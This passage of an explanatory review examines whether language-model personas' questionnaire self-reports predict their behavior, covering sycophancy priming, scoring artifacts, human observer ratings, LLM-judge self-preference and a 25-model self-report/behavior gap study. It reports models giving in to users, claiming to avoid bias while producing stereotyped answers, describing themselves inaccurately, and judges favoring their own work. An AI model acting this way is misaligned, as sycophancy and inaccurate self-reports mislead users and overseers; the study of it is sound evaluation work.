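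A drop like the one for sycophancy could mean that the model describes itself differently in a new conversation, or that it behaves differently. The last two columns help distinguish these explanations. For sycophancy, the self-reports from the two arrangements still correlated at .59. If only the self-reports had changed, the original .47 should have fallen to roughly .47 × .59, or .28. It fell to −.07 because the behavior had also changed, so much that sycophancy scores from the two arrangements were unrelated. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that having the questionnaire in the conversation had shaped the model's behavior.

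The models' average behavior makes the same point more plainly:

| Questionnaire in the conversation | Gave in to the user | Cards turned over |
|---|---|---|
| Items about independent judgment, or about avoiding losses | 0% | 8.1 |
| Items about deferring, or about seeking gains | 43% | 18.9 |
| Big Five items | 17% | 13.2 |
| None | 55% | 8.9 |

The models almost never gave in to the user after rating statements about independent judgment, but they gave in more than half the time without a questionnaire. A developer who tested for sycophancy right after asking about independence would greatly underestimate how often the model gives in to users who haven't given it a questionnaire first.

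The Big Five row shows that a questionnaire can change average behavior without its answers predicting that behavior. Personality items that never mentioned deference or gambling cut sycophancy from 55% to 17% and added more than four cards to the average gamble, yet the models' answers to those items predicted neither behavior. Here the wording of the questions, or just the presence of a questionnaire, seems to have mattered more than the ratings. For the planned-behavior items, the design can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the ratings, because each conversation contained both the name of a policy and the model's ratings of it.

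### What the alignment score does to the correlations

The correlations between separate conversations are harder to interpret than the averages, because of how the researchers scored alignment. If a model gives in to the user 90% of the time, its alignment is .90 with the deferring policy and .10 with the independent one. In the separate conversations, the task mentioned no policy, but the paper's description suggests that the researchers still scored the behavior against both. An invented model shows what follows from this:

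| Policy in the questionnaire | Intention (1 to 7) | Gave in, same conversation | Alignment | Gave in, separate conversation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judgment | 6 | 0% | 1.00 | 90% | .10 |
| Deferring | 3 | 40% | .40 | 90% | .90 |

Intention and alignment correlate at +1 in the same conversation and −1 in separate ones. The two sets of alignment scores also correlate at −1, although the model behaved identically in both separate conversations. If it had given in 10% of the time by default instead of 90%, the last column would be .90 and .10, and both negative correlations would be positive.

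With this scoring, the correlation across separate conversations mostly tests whether a model's usual behavior fits the policy it prefers in its questionnaire answers. That is a sensible test, but readers might mistake it for a test of whether runs with stronger intentions lead to more of the intended behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues note that, for every task except risk-taking, the points for the same-conversation runs form two clusters, one per policy, and that the correlation comes from the gap between them.

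The same scoring could produce the behavior-with-behavior correlations of about −.90 to −.96 that the paper reports for sycophancy in Qwen 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. The conclusion that priming changed their behavior does not depend on those correlations, because all three models almost never gave in during some of the same-conversation runs but gave in at least 75% of the time when the conversations were separate.

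As a check on whether general response habits explained the results, the researchers also calculated how much each model's ratings and unadjusted behavior changed between the two policies. In the card game, larger changes in intention went with larger changes in the number of cards (.46), which is good evidence of a link within a shared conversation. For sycophancy the correlation was −.02. The items about independence made the models more independent, but a model whose stated intentions changed more did not change its behavior more. (The check does not suit honesty, where the two policies, reporting well-calibrated confidence and keeping confidence stable, are not opposites.)

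### Should an inverse relation count as support?

Kocielnik and colleagues interpret the implicit-bias result as a sign of stable associations in the models. They think safety training taught the models to reject bias explicitly but left these associations in place. They compare this to compensatory effort in people, where someone motivated to suppress a bias may show more of it.

The Theory of Planned Behavior did not predict this, however. It covers deliberate acts, and the researchers included the implicit test partly as a control that should not show the usual link with intention. A correlation near zero would have fitted that expectation. In people, explicit and implicit measures of bias correlate weakly and positively, at about .15 to .25 according to the paper, and only occasionally inversely. A correlation of −.59 or −.66 fits neither pattern. If positive, absent and inverse relations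 can all count as support for the theory, it is hard to test.

The way alignment is scored could explain the negative correlation more simply. Suppose every model says it intends to categorize without bias, then produces the same stereotyped word assignments regardless of the items. Each model's alignment would be low for the policy it endorses and high for the one it rejects, making the correlation strongly negative. This would also explain why behavior in the two arrangements correlates at .98, since the scoring alone would make alignment low for one policy and high for the other in both arrangements.

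The paper's other analyses fit this explanation. Stated intentions changed a lot between the two policies, but behavior changed little. Across models, average intention was almost unrelated to average alignment (a standardized slope of −.03). With unadjusted bias scores, changes in intention and behavior had a weak positive correlation of .16. The data are good evidence that these models claim to avoid bias and then produce stereotyped answers, but much weaker evidence that stronger claims go with more bias.

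It is also unclear what makes the test implicit for a language model. The human version uses reaction times to catch associations before people can correct them. In the text version, the model is told to sort words like "peace" and "hostile" under "Black" or "White" and to add nothing else, so a stereotyped answer may partly reflect compliance with a strange instruction.

### What separate conversations still share

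The surviving correlation for honesty, .53, is the best candidate for a stable state in this study, but a new conversation removes only one thing the two measurements share. They still share the model's training, the temperature, the seed and the system prompt. One system prompt was empty, one told the model to be a helpful assistant, and one told it to respond to instructions. Kocielnik and colleagues believe these prompts shifted the self-reports in a repeatable way. If a prompt also shifts behavior, it is a common cause of both, like the trait adjectives in Marta's prompt.

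Honesty also has a behavior measure that resembles a questionnaire. The model rates its agreement with statements about confidence from 1 to 7, then rates its confidence in its answers from 0 to 10. A general tendency toward high or low numbers could affect both, even in separate conversations. This may be why the only positive correlation to survive well was on the task where the "behavior" is another rating. The researchers' check for response habits might have shown whether it is, but the check doesn't work for honesty.

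The .53 also comes mostly from three of the eleven models. Across separate conversations, attitude and honesty correlated at .97 for Llama 3.3 70B, .95 for Qwen 235B and .86 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. For seven of the other eight models, the correlation was .15 or lower, so the median model showed little or no relation. The paper averages correlations after a standard transformation (Fisher's z) that stretches values near 1, which gives those three models even more influence.

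Kocielnik and colleagues report that, with all data pooled for each model, only two of the 11 models keep a significantly positive relation across conversations. Claude 4.5 Haiku went from .75 to .65, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from .38 to .66. Qwen 235B fell the most, from .72 to −.14. Losing context priming should not strengthen a relation, so Llama's increase needs another explanation. Perhaps its usual behavior happens to fit the policies it endorses.

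"Two of 11" also overstates how widespread the collapse was. Only six models had a clearly positive pooled relation in the shared conversation, so four lost it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, started at −.53. The pooled figures also include the implicit-bias task, so the inverse relation that the researchers interpret as a stable disposition lowers a model's coherence score.

### Thirty personas

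Changing the temperature and random seed does not give a model a particular character to keep across conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 30 short descriptions from a public collection, such as "a former Olympic discus thrower" and "a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians", and kept the temperature and seed fixed.

The personas made the self-reports more repeatable. The correlation between intention ratings in the two arrangements rose from .53 to .67. For Big Five openness, it rose from .01 to .61, so the same character now received a similar openness score each time. For conscientiousness, it rose only from .03 to .06, probably because a job title is a better guide to someone's interests than to their tidiness.

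The relation to behavior did not recover. These are the correlations across separate conversations:

| Task and predictor | Changed settings | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, intention | −.07 | .09 |
| Honesty, attitude | .53 | .38 |
| Risk-taking, intention | .12 | .10 |
| Implicit bias, intention | −.66 | −.63 |

No model gained a positive pooled relation. The two models that already had one kept it, but it weakened to .50 for Llama 3.3 70B and .40 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Most of the apparent decline in honesty came from the three models with very high correlations, and a second analysis that gave them less weight found almost no change.

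Kocielnik and colleagues warn on this basis that a customized persona may describe itself distinctively without acting distinctively. The evidence supports the warning for personas like theirs. But a discus thrower has no obvious reason to give in to users more often than a bus driver does, and the descriptions increased the spread of intention ratings by only about a quarter, an increase that was not statistically significant. A prompt like Marta's, which states the relevant trait, would probably separate the characters more. It might also restore the correlation, but then the prompt would be the most likely reason for the agreement.

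## Self-ratings compared with outside observers

A customer who has haggled with Marta could also rate her agreeableness. The customer will make mistakes, perhaps because of a bad mood or a liking for hardware shops, but is unlikely to make the same ones as the model that answered Marta's questionnaire. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the μx·μy term in the earlier formula is zero, and rating habits cannot inflate the correlation.

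An outside observer replaces only the scorer, though. The persona prompt is still a common cause of the answers and the conduct.

### What an observer can judge

David Funder's realistic accuracy model (1995) describes how one person comes to judge another's personality correctly. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) organizes a review of 263 samples around this model. In the model, a judgment is accurate only if four steps succeed. Marta must do something that reflects her agreeableness (relevance), and the customer must be in a position to see it (availability). The customer must then notice it (detection) and interpret it correctly (utilization), for example by not mistaking a clearance discount for kindness.

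Extraversion is easier for observers to judge than neuroticism or openness because it shows in what people do, while the other two consist largely of feelings and thoughts. Agreeableness is hard to judge for a different reason, which is that people like to seem agreeable and may hide evidence that they aren't.

Simine Vazire's 2010 model of self-other knowledge asymmetry predicts who will judge a trait better. It starts from the observation that some things about a person are easy for others to see and some are almost never visible to them. *An integrative approach to more nuanced estimates of personality–job–performance relations* (Wihler, Blickle and colleagues, 2022) repeats this observation. People should therefore be better judges of their own anxiety than others are. Others should be better judges of traits on which people flatter themselves, such as intelligence, and everyone should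 do about equally well on visible traits such as talkativeness. In line with the prediction about anxiety, Connelly and Ones cite two studies in which self-ratings predicted people's daily records of their emotions better than observers' ratings did.

This asymmetry only partly applies to personas. A person has private thoughts and feelings to report, but the main influence on a persona's answers that a customer can't see is the prompt, which the researcher already has.

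People's self-ratings agree more with the ratings of observers who are close to them. For conscientiousness, Connelly and Ones found an average correlation of .42 with family members, .38 with friends, .18 with colleagues and .13 with strangers, so seeing someone every working day evidently adds little to agreement. Self-ratings correlated .44 with roommates' ratings, but .24 with the ratings of people who merely lived in the same house or dormitory.

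### Who predicts performance better

Agreement can't show who is right when a person and an observer disagree. For that, researchers compare how well each rating predicts an outcome. The table gives average correlations from Connelly and Ones, without statistical corrections and for a single observer. The self-rating figures come from earlier meta-analyses, two of them in the case of grades. (Emotional stability is the opposite of neuroticism.)

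| Trait | Job performance, observer | Job performance, self | Grades, observer | Grades, self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .23 | .12 | .37 | .23 and .17 |
| Emotional stability | .14 | .06 | .25 | .20 and .00 |
| Openness | .18 | .03 | .17 | .13 and .07 |
| Agreeableness | .13 | .06 | .01 | .01 and .04 |
| Extraversion | .08 | .06 | .32 | .07 and −.02 |

Observers' ratings predicted better than self-ratings in almost every comparison, although the observer figures each rest on only four to nine samples. After correction for unreliable performance measures, conscientiousness correlated with job performance at .20 when self-rated, .29 when rated by one observer, and .31 when both ratings were combined, so the self-rating added almost nothing to the observer's. Connelly and Ones excluded correlations in which the same supervisor had rated an employee's personality and work,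 because common method bias would have inflated them.

*Validity of Observer Ratings of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits* (Oh, Wang and Mount, 2011) reached the same conclusion about job performance. Observers' ratings of all five traits predicted performance. Adding them to self-ratings improved the prediction, but adding self-ratings to observers' ratings did not. The University of Iowa (2013) reports that the analysis covered 15 earlier studies and found observers' ratings to be twice as strong a predictor as self-ratings. The two meta-analyses appeared within a year of each other and probably share many studies, so they are not really independent.

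*A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality?* (2012), a study of 291 raters of 97 people, found that observers who knew a person only outside work still predicted job performance better than self-ratings did. Seeing the person at work therefore does not fully explain why observers predict better. People who overestimated their own agreeableness and conscientiousness also performed worse, which suggests that the self-ratings were less accurate.

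However, some of the observers' advantage may come from how the outcome is measured, since job performance scores are often another observer's opinion. Wihler and colleagues cite an analysis in which raters' individual quirks accounted for 62% of the variance in performance ratings, and their position (such as boss or colleague) for another 19%. Two people in one office may well share an opinion of a third, like the parents in Lance's example. Grades depend less on shared opinions of this kind, but the observers' advantage for conscientiousness was at least as large when the outcome was grades.

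### Halo and shared stereotypes

Thorndike discovered the halo effect in observers' ratings, so using observers doesn't remove it. The high correlation between observed extraversion and grades (.32) is a likely example. Connelly and Ones report that the strongest correlations came from ratings by school principals, referees and interviewers, while those from friends and classmates were much lower and sometimes negative. The adult raters may have met ambitious students who were lively in an interview, and rated the ambition as extraversion.

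Halo is easiest to suspect when the same observers rate both personality and skill, as one pool of observers did in *Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews*. Their ratings of agreeableness correlated .84 with their ratings of skill at supporting and cooperating in one interview format and .42 in another. Two questionnaires for the same trait rarely correlate much higher than .84, so halo may have raised that figure, though agreeable people may really cooperate better.

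Observers also differ in whom they like, and Connelly and Ones think this is why even close acquaintances judge agreeableness idiosyncratically. Averaging over several observers reduces this error. Connelly and Ones estimate that a reliability of .80 requires five raters for the traits that are easiest to judge and the best-placed observers, and nine or ten in more typical cases.

Averaging observers' ratings does not remove the bias from a stereotype they all share. If ten customers assume that a soft-spoken shopkeeper is honest, they will agree with one another and may all be wrong. A model may have learned the same stereotype from text that people wrote. Using human observers therefore reduces the overlap in errors that occurs when a model scores its own persona, but probably does not eliminate it.

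### Five hundred chatbots with one user each

In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an early comparison of personas' self-reports with human observers' ratings. They wrote 100 personality descriptions, each using five adjectives, such as "extremely kind", to set one Big Five trait very high or very low. They paired each description with five roles (job interviewer, public service adviser, supportive companion, travel planner and tutor) to make 500 chatbots, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each of 500 people talked to one chatbot, for eight turns on average, then rated its personality on a 15-item questionnaire. GPT-4o, playing each persona, answered the same questionnaire and two longer ones.

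The table shows part of a multitrait-multimethod matrix: the correlations between two measures of the same trait. The first column of figures gives the average correlation across the three pairs of questionnaires. For a human comparison, the last column gives the correlation between people's self-ratings and strangers' first impressions of them, from Connelly and Ones.

| Trait | Self-report with self-report | Self-report with user's rating | In people, self-rating with strangers' ratings |
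|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .86 | .58 | .16 |
| Neuroticism | .86 | .33 | .13 |
| Conscientiousness | .87 | .24 | .18 |
| Openness | .85 | .23 | .25 |
| Extraversion | .87 | .20 | .28 |

Zou and colleagues present the agreement between the three questionnaires as convergent validity. By Campbell and Fiske's standard it is closer to reliability, because the questionnaires are so alike and GPT-4o answered all of them from the same adjectives. Only the users' ratings came from a different method, and GPT-4o's self-reports correlated much less strongly with them for every trait except agreeableness. The self-reports also distinguished the traits less clearly than the users' ratings did, and every pair of traits except conscientiousness and openness correlated more strongly in the self-reports.

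Zou and colleagues conclude that the chatbots' self-reports have low validity. That seems harsh given the human figures, since strangers' ratings agree with people's self-ratings no better on the whole. The comparison is rough because the chatbots' adjectives were extreme, which should make a chatbot easier to judge than a person, but only a fifth of the chatbots had adjectives about any given trait, which should make them harder to judge.

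The random error that comes with relying on one user per chatbot also lowers the correlations. With a single rating, there is no way to measure how much two users would have agreed. The human figures allow a guess. If it takes nine or ten raters to reach a reliability of .80, one rater's reliability is about .30, and

observed correlation = correlation with a very large panel × √.30

The .20 for extraversion would then rise to .37 with a large panel of users, and the .33 for neuroticism to .60. The same correction would put agreeableness above 1, which is impossible, so users must have judged that trait more reliably than guessed.

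Noisy ratings can be only part of the explanation, because random error does not change the average difference between two groups of chatbots, and for most traits that difference was small. On a five-point scale, averaged over the five jobs, users rated the very agreeable chatbots 2.4 points higher on agreeableness than the very disagreeable ones. For the other four traits, the difference was between 0.5 and 1.0 points. Users gave the extremely conscientious tutors an average of 4.20 for conscientiousness and the extremely unconscientious ones 4.17, perhaps because GPT-4o explains a topic in tidy steps whatever its persona.

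This is a failure of relevance, in Funder's terms. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the jobs gave some traits little chance to show. For example, one questionnaire item is "love large parties", which a tutor has no occasion to show. The correlations between self-reports and users' ratings varied accordingly. For conscientiousness, they were .44 for the public service adviser, .39 for the travel planner, .03 for the tutor and −.03 for the supportive companion. For agreeableness, which can show in almost any conversation, they stayed between .54 and .60. The self-reports may therefore have matched the prompts well but been a poor guide to how most of the chatbots behaved.

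### Personality and user experience

The chatbots' self-reports correlated only weakly with how much people liked using them. Zou and colleagues had 433 of the users complete a user experience questionnaire, and its scores correlated with the self-reports at between −.17 and .17 across all traits and jobs. Users' own perceptions of the chatbots' personalities correlated far more strongly with their experience. For the travel planner, experience correlated .76 with perceived conscientiousness, .71 with perceived agreeableness and −.55 with perceived neuroticism.

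Zou and colleagues treat this contrast as evidence against the self-reports, but it compares a same-source correlation with a different-source one. The same user rated the travel planner's personality and the experience of using it, minutes apart, so someone delighted with an itinerary might rate both highly.

Users' general impressions of the travel planner may have influenced how agreeable they rated it. Its self-reported agreeableness correlated .60 with users' ratings of its agreeableness, and those ratings correlated .71 with enjoyment. If people enjoyed the planner because it acted agreeably, its self-reports should have correlated with enjoyment at about .60 × .71, or .43. The actual correlation was .08. Either prompting for agreeableness also had an effect that users disliked, or much of the .71 came from users' general impressions rather than the chatbot's conduct. For the other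 four jobs, the same calculation predicts correlations between .08 and .20. The actual correlations ranged from −.04 to .15, too close to the predictions to distinguish with fewer than 100 users per job.

### Simulated students whose behavior drifts

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, observed personas repeatedly over one conversation. Five models played students whose prompts described high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, such as losing focus and interrupting others. In one version, the student talked freely with a friend about the school day for nine turns. After every third turn, the persona answered an ADHD questionnaire, and observers filled in a matching form about the latest three turns. Both forms are scored from 0 to 36. The persona answered the questionnaire in a separate copy of the conversation, so its answers could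 not influence what the student said next.

The self-reports hardly changed between the first and last checks, with the high-symptom students' score moving by 0.1 points. Over the same period, the observers' score fell by 4.0 points for these students and by 2.8 for the moderate-symptom students. In another version, fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework replaced the friend's open questions, and the observers' score for the high-symptom students fell by only 0.1 points. Conversations about a workday showed a similar pattern.

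Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the students may have had fewer chances to show their symptoms as the conversation moved to other subjects, so the models did not necessarily drop the character gradually while still claiming to be it. The fixed questions restored those chances, but they may also have led the students to mention symptoms, since one asked whether the student had "any challenges in working with others". The stable self-reports are also weak evidence that the character lasted, because the persona prompt presumably stayed in the model's context throughout and the model could read its symptoms from the prompt again for each questionnaire.

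The gap between self-report and observer scores was even larger for a student with no assigned symptoms. In a separate experiment with single responses, personas with the prompt "You are a student" scored 18.2 on the self-report, about the same as the moderate-symptom students, but observers gave them only 4.4. The midpoint of the scale is 18, so a habit of choosing middling answers could explain the self-report score. The observers also had less evidence of symptoms to rate, because the researchers asked only the other personas to show how ADHD affected them.

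The observers in this study were three language models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not see the persona prompts, and the researchers averaged their scores. But all three also played students, and Gemini played the friend as well. When one of them played the student, its rating of its own role-play made up a third of the observers' score.

Five psychologists checked the models' ratings of 20 workday accounts from the single-response experiment and agreed with them very closely (.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). No person rated the conversations in which the drift appeared. The three models agreed less well with one another on those conversations, at .72 for the school conversations (95% confidence interval .25 to .87).

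Using models as observers does not by itself explain the drift. A model that is equally harsh or lenient with every student makes the same error at turn 3 and turn 9, so the error cancels out when the change is calculated. A shared stereotype of ADHD is more worrying. If the students express their symptoms through stock remarks about lost homework, and the observers look for those remarks, the scores measure how often the remarks appear. A teacher might instead notice that a student never answers the question, and see no decline. The observers also mostly rated the student's account of the day, which is closer to another form of self-description than to classroom behavior.

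### Perceived personality or measured conduct

An observer's rating and a count of what a persona did can disagree. Suppose Marta tells a customer she would love to help, asks after his children and takes one dollar off the drill. He may rate her as very agreeable, while a rule that counts discounts puts her near the bottom. If she rates her own agreeableness at 4.75, her rating agrees with the customer's but not with the discount-based score.

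The case for using perceived personality is strongest when the goal is to make a particular impression. Someone who designs a supportive companion wants it to come across as warm, and the people who talk to it are the best judges of whether it does. Research on people also supports giving reputation some weight. In an interview with the Association for Psychological Science, Oh describes observer ratings as a measure of reputation and self-reports as a measure of self-identity. University of Toronto's *Reputation is key to predicting performance* describes a study in which 455 South Korean military cadets rated themselves and three fellow cadets rated each of them. Peers' views of a cadet that the cadet did not share predicted performance better than either the views only the cadet held or the views they all shared.

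But cadets earn their reputations by living and training together, where a lazy or selfish comrade makes life harder for the others. A chatbot's user forms an impression in eight turns, mostly from the chatbot's tone. There is no good reason to expect that impression to predict what the chatbot will do when a customer demands a refund it should refuse. To find that out, the developer needs to measure how often the chatbot grants such refunds.

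Testing whether a persona seems agreeable requires human raters, preferably several for each persona, while testing whether it acts agreeably requires a record of its conduct. Researchers could use existing data to check how far human ratings can stand in for that record. Zou and colleagues have published the transcripts of their 500 conversations, so someone could count how often each chatbot gave way to a request or snapped at the user, and compare the counts with the users' ratings and GPT-4o's own ratings.

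## When a language model rates the behavior

Zou and colleagues needed 500 people to get one rating per chatbot. A reliable rating may require nine or ten raters, which would have raised the total to about 5,000 people. Many researchers use an LLM judge instead because it is faster and cheaper. But the self-report and the behavior score then both come from language models, and they may share errors even if the models are different.

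### Three possible judges

A researcher who wants a rating of Marta's kindness from 1 to 5 can ask the model that played her at the end of the conversation, give the transcript to a second copy of that model in a new conversation, or give it to a different model.

| Who rates Marta's kindness | Is the persona prompt in view? | Is the judge rating its own writing? | Does it share standards with the model that answered as Marta? |
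|---|---|---|---|
| The model that played her, in the same conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A second copy of that model, in a new conversation | Only if the researcher includes it | Yes | Yes |
| A different model | Only if the researcher includes it | No | Probably in part |

A model that rates its own performance in the same conversation can see the persona prompt, so the prompt may influence the rating, a problem called criterion contamination. If Marta's questionnaire is also in the conversation, the rating may just repeat it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) also found that models often rate an action more favorably when it appears as their own earlier turn than when it appears in a new conversation.

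Like a response habit, a judge's bias changes the correlation across personas only if it raises some shopkeepers' ratings more than others'. Most models are polite and orderly by default, so a judge that favors familiar writing could rate Marta more generously than a surly shopkeeper whose lines sound less like the model's usual output. That would strengthen the correlation between the ratings and self-reported agreeableness.

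When each case is a model that rates itself, even a bias that is constant within each model is a problem, because its size differs between models. A model that rates itself too favorably on the questionnaire may also rate its own transcript too favorably.

### Preference for a model's own work

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing who wrote them. A model may rank its own answer first because it really is the best, so the researchers compared the ranks that different judges gave the same answer:

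self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

A model's self-preference is the number of places higher it ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. It averaged 1.22 places and was positive for all eight models, from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about half as large for simulated consultations with patients. Hiding the models' names did not reduce the preference, which was slightly weaker, by 0.09 places, when the judges could see them.

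Persona studies usually collect ratings rather than ranks, and the ratings were less consistent than the ranks. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash rated its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other judges did, while GPT-5.6 Terra rated its own 0.75 points lower. Yet Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did. Terra may rate all answers strictly, but its own a little less so. If each model in a study rated its own behavior, the ratings would reflect these differences in strictness as well as any differences in conduct.

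Part of this preference may come from the model making the same error when it answers and when it judges. A model with wrong information about a drug will put it in the answer and then fail to mark the answer down. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing a judge's wrong or inferior answer with an equally poor answer from another model. If the judge favors its own work, it should rate the replacement lower.

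About half of the earlier results they re-examined were no longer statistically significant under this test. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B was less likely to vote for its own wrong answers than for another model's. Qwen 2.5 32B still favored its own inferior replies to general requests by about 12 percentage points. Ansari and colleagues tested larger, newer models, but their measure does not rule out shared misunderstandings either.

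The distinction matters less for a persona study than for a contest between models, because the same misunderstanding can shape both the behavior and the score, whether or not this counts as self-preference. If a model mistakes constant apologizing for kindness, it will make Marta apologize constantly, and a second copy will give her a high rating for it.

An earlier paper, *Beyond the Surface* (2025), reported that a model's writing style and the data used late in its training both affect the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the preference stronger for outputs that the judge recognized as its own.

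Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style altogether. Ten models each picked sets of 20 story elements from the same 200 ready-made sentences, then rated all the sets from 1 to 7 without knowing who had picked them. The choices were still distinctive, and a simple classifier identified the model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. Seven of the ten models gave their own sets higher average ratings. But the preference fell to 0.003 points once the researchers accounted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's sets, and left out two judges that gave almost everything one of two scores. (With those two included, it was 0.18.)

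Labeling a set "your own selection" instead of another model's had a clearer effect, raising its rating by about 0.4 points whether or not the label was true. When a model rates Marta in the same conversation in which it played her, the conversation already shows that the work is its own, even without a label.

### Errors that different models share

Using a different model removes self-preference, but not mistakes that many models make. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two replies in 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at .56 on average. Hossain and colleagues convert such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

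effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) · average error correlation]

With an average error correlation of .56, these three judges are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × .56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Ten weaker judges, built from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of .21 and were worth about 3.5. The formula describes how much averaging reduces random variation, not how accurate the majority is. The three strong judges' majority was right 93% of the time, far more often than the ten weaker judges' majority.

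*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the developer made little difference, with errors correlating at .42 between strong judges from different developers and .40 between Google's own models. The errors of strong and weak judges correlated at only .07, so a panel that mixes them may be more independent than one of the leading model from each company.

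Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, where accurate judges would all be marked wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly reports that LLM judges and another kind of automatic grader agreed with one another more than with the reference labels. It lists possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters, but concludes that its data cannot separate them.

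Comparing two judge models can reveal a bias that only one of them has, but not one they share, so their agreement is a weak check on the ratings. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, treats LLM ratings as estimates of how people would perceive a persona, and compares two judge models to see whether the choice of judge matters.

In the earlier worked example, a true correlation of .20 appeared as .35 with one source and .10 with two unrelated sources. If the two sources' methods correlate at .56, the shared method adds .25 × .56, or .14, so the observed correlation is about .24. The .56 comes from a different task, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that changing the judge removes only part of the inflation.

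### Twenty-five models, 151 people and three judges

The key question for a persona study is whether judges share errors with the self-report. Juan Manuel Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Contreras mainly wanted to find out whether self-reports predict behavior badly because the questionnaires ask about human traits, and so wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. There were 240 statements to rate from 1 to 5 and 60 scenarios with four possible responses. One statement reads, "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for."

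Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation and without a persona. A factor analysis grouped 100 of the items into five scales, each with a Cronbach's alpha of at least .93.

Each model also answered 20 everyday requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations, five times each, which produced 2,500 replies. 151 people rated 300 of these replies, usually about three people per reply. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated all the replies, except that no judge rated a model from its own developer. This exception rules out self-preference and preference for sibling models, but not standards shared by models from different developers.

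These are correlations across the 25 models:

| Scale | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings | Self-report and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to and engages with the user) | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgment) | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness (is cautious, refuses doubtful requests) | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
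| Boldness (is original and opinionated) | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity (adds preambles, disclaimers and offers) | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 | .71 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | | |

People and judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports matched neither. Guardedness is the clearest case, because people rated it most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, yet people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

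Noisy ratings could in principle hide a real relationship. To allow for this, Contreras divided each correlation by the highest value it could have reached given the reliability of both measures:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of self-report × reliability of people's ratings)

To estimate the reliability of people's ratings, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into random halves and checked how well the two sets of model averages agreed, then adjusted for the smaller number of ratings in each half. Reliability for verbosity was .31, so even a perfect relationship would have appeared as a correlation of about .56. The observed .40 is 71% of that. The correction makes little difference for the other four scales because their correlations are near zero and stay near zero after division by .56 or .78.

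Verbosity is an uncertain, partial exception. Before correction, the 95% confidence interval for the .40 ran from −.18 to .70, and the correction widens the interval as it increases the estimate. Comparing the models on one request at a time gives some further support. The correlation averaged .22 across the 20 requests and was positive for 13 of them.

The self-reports do not seem to capture length, since they correlated at only .12 with the number of words a model wrote. People's ratings of verbosity correlated at .44 with word count and the judges' at .87, so the judges' ratings were close to a measure of length alone. This may be why they matched the self-reports less well than people's ratings did.

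The correction also treats the self-reports as almost perfectly reliable, because each model gave nearly the same answers whenever it was shown the same statements. But when Contreras compared the statements with the scenarios written for the same behaviors, the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders (an average correlation of −.07). A model's self-report may depend heavily on the form of the question, and repeating the same question cannot reveal this.

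### Testing for a single common factor

On responsiveness, the self-reports correlated .53 with the judges' ratings and .18 with people's. One possible explanation, which Contreras tested with an inequality, is that people's ratings are noisier.

Suppose the self-report, the judges' rating and people's rating all reflect one underlying quality, with weights a, b and c between 0 and 1, and have nothing else in common. Then

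r(self, judges) = a · b

r(judges, people) = b · c

r(self, people) = a · c

Multiplying the first two correlations gives a · b² · c, which is b² times the third. Since b² cannot be more than 1,

r(self, people) ≥ r(self, judges) × r(judges, people)

For responsiveness, the product on the right is .32 (calculated from unrounded correlations), but the correlation on the left is only .18. Noise in people's ratings can't explain the shortfall, because it lowers c, which appears on both sides. To make the numbers fit, b² would have to be nearly 1.8, which is impossible.

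Taken at face value, the figures therefore require a second component, most naturally something that the judges and the self-reports share but people lack. Contreras suggests that training has given models a common idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which they use both to describe themselves and to rate one another. If so, the quality that people also see could account for at most .18 / .59, or .31, of the .53. The other .22 or more would come from this shared standard.

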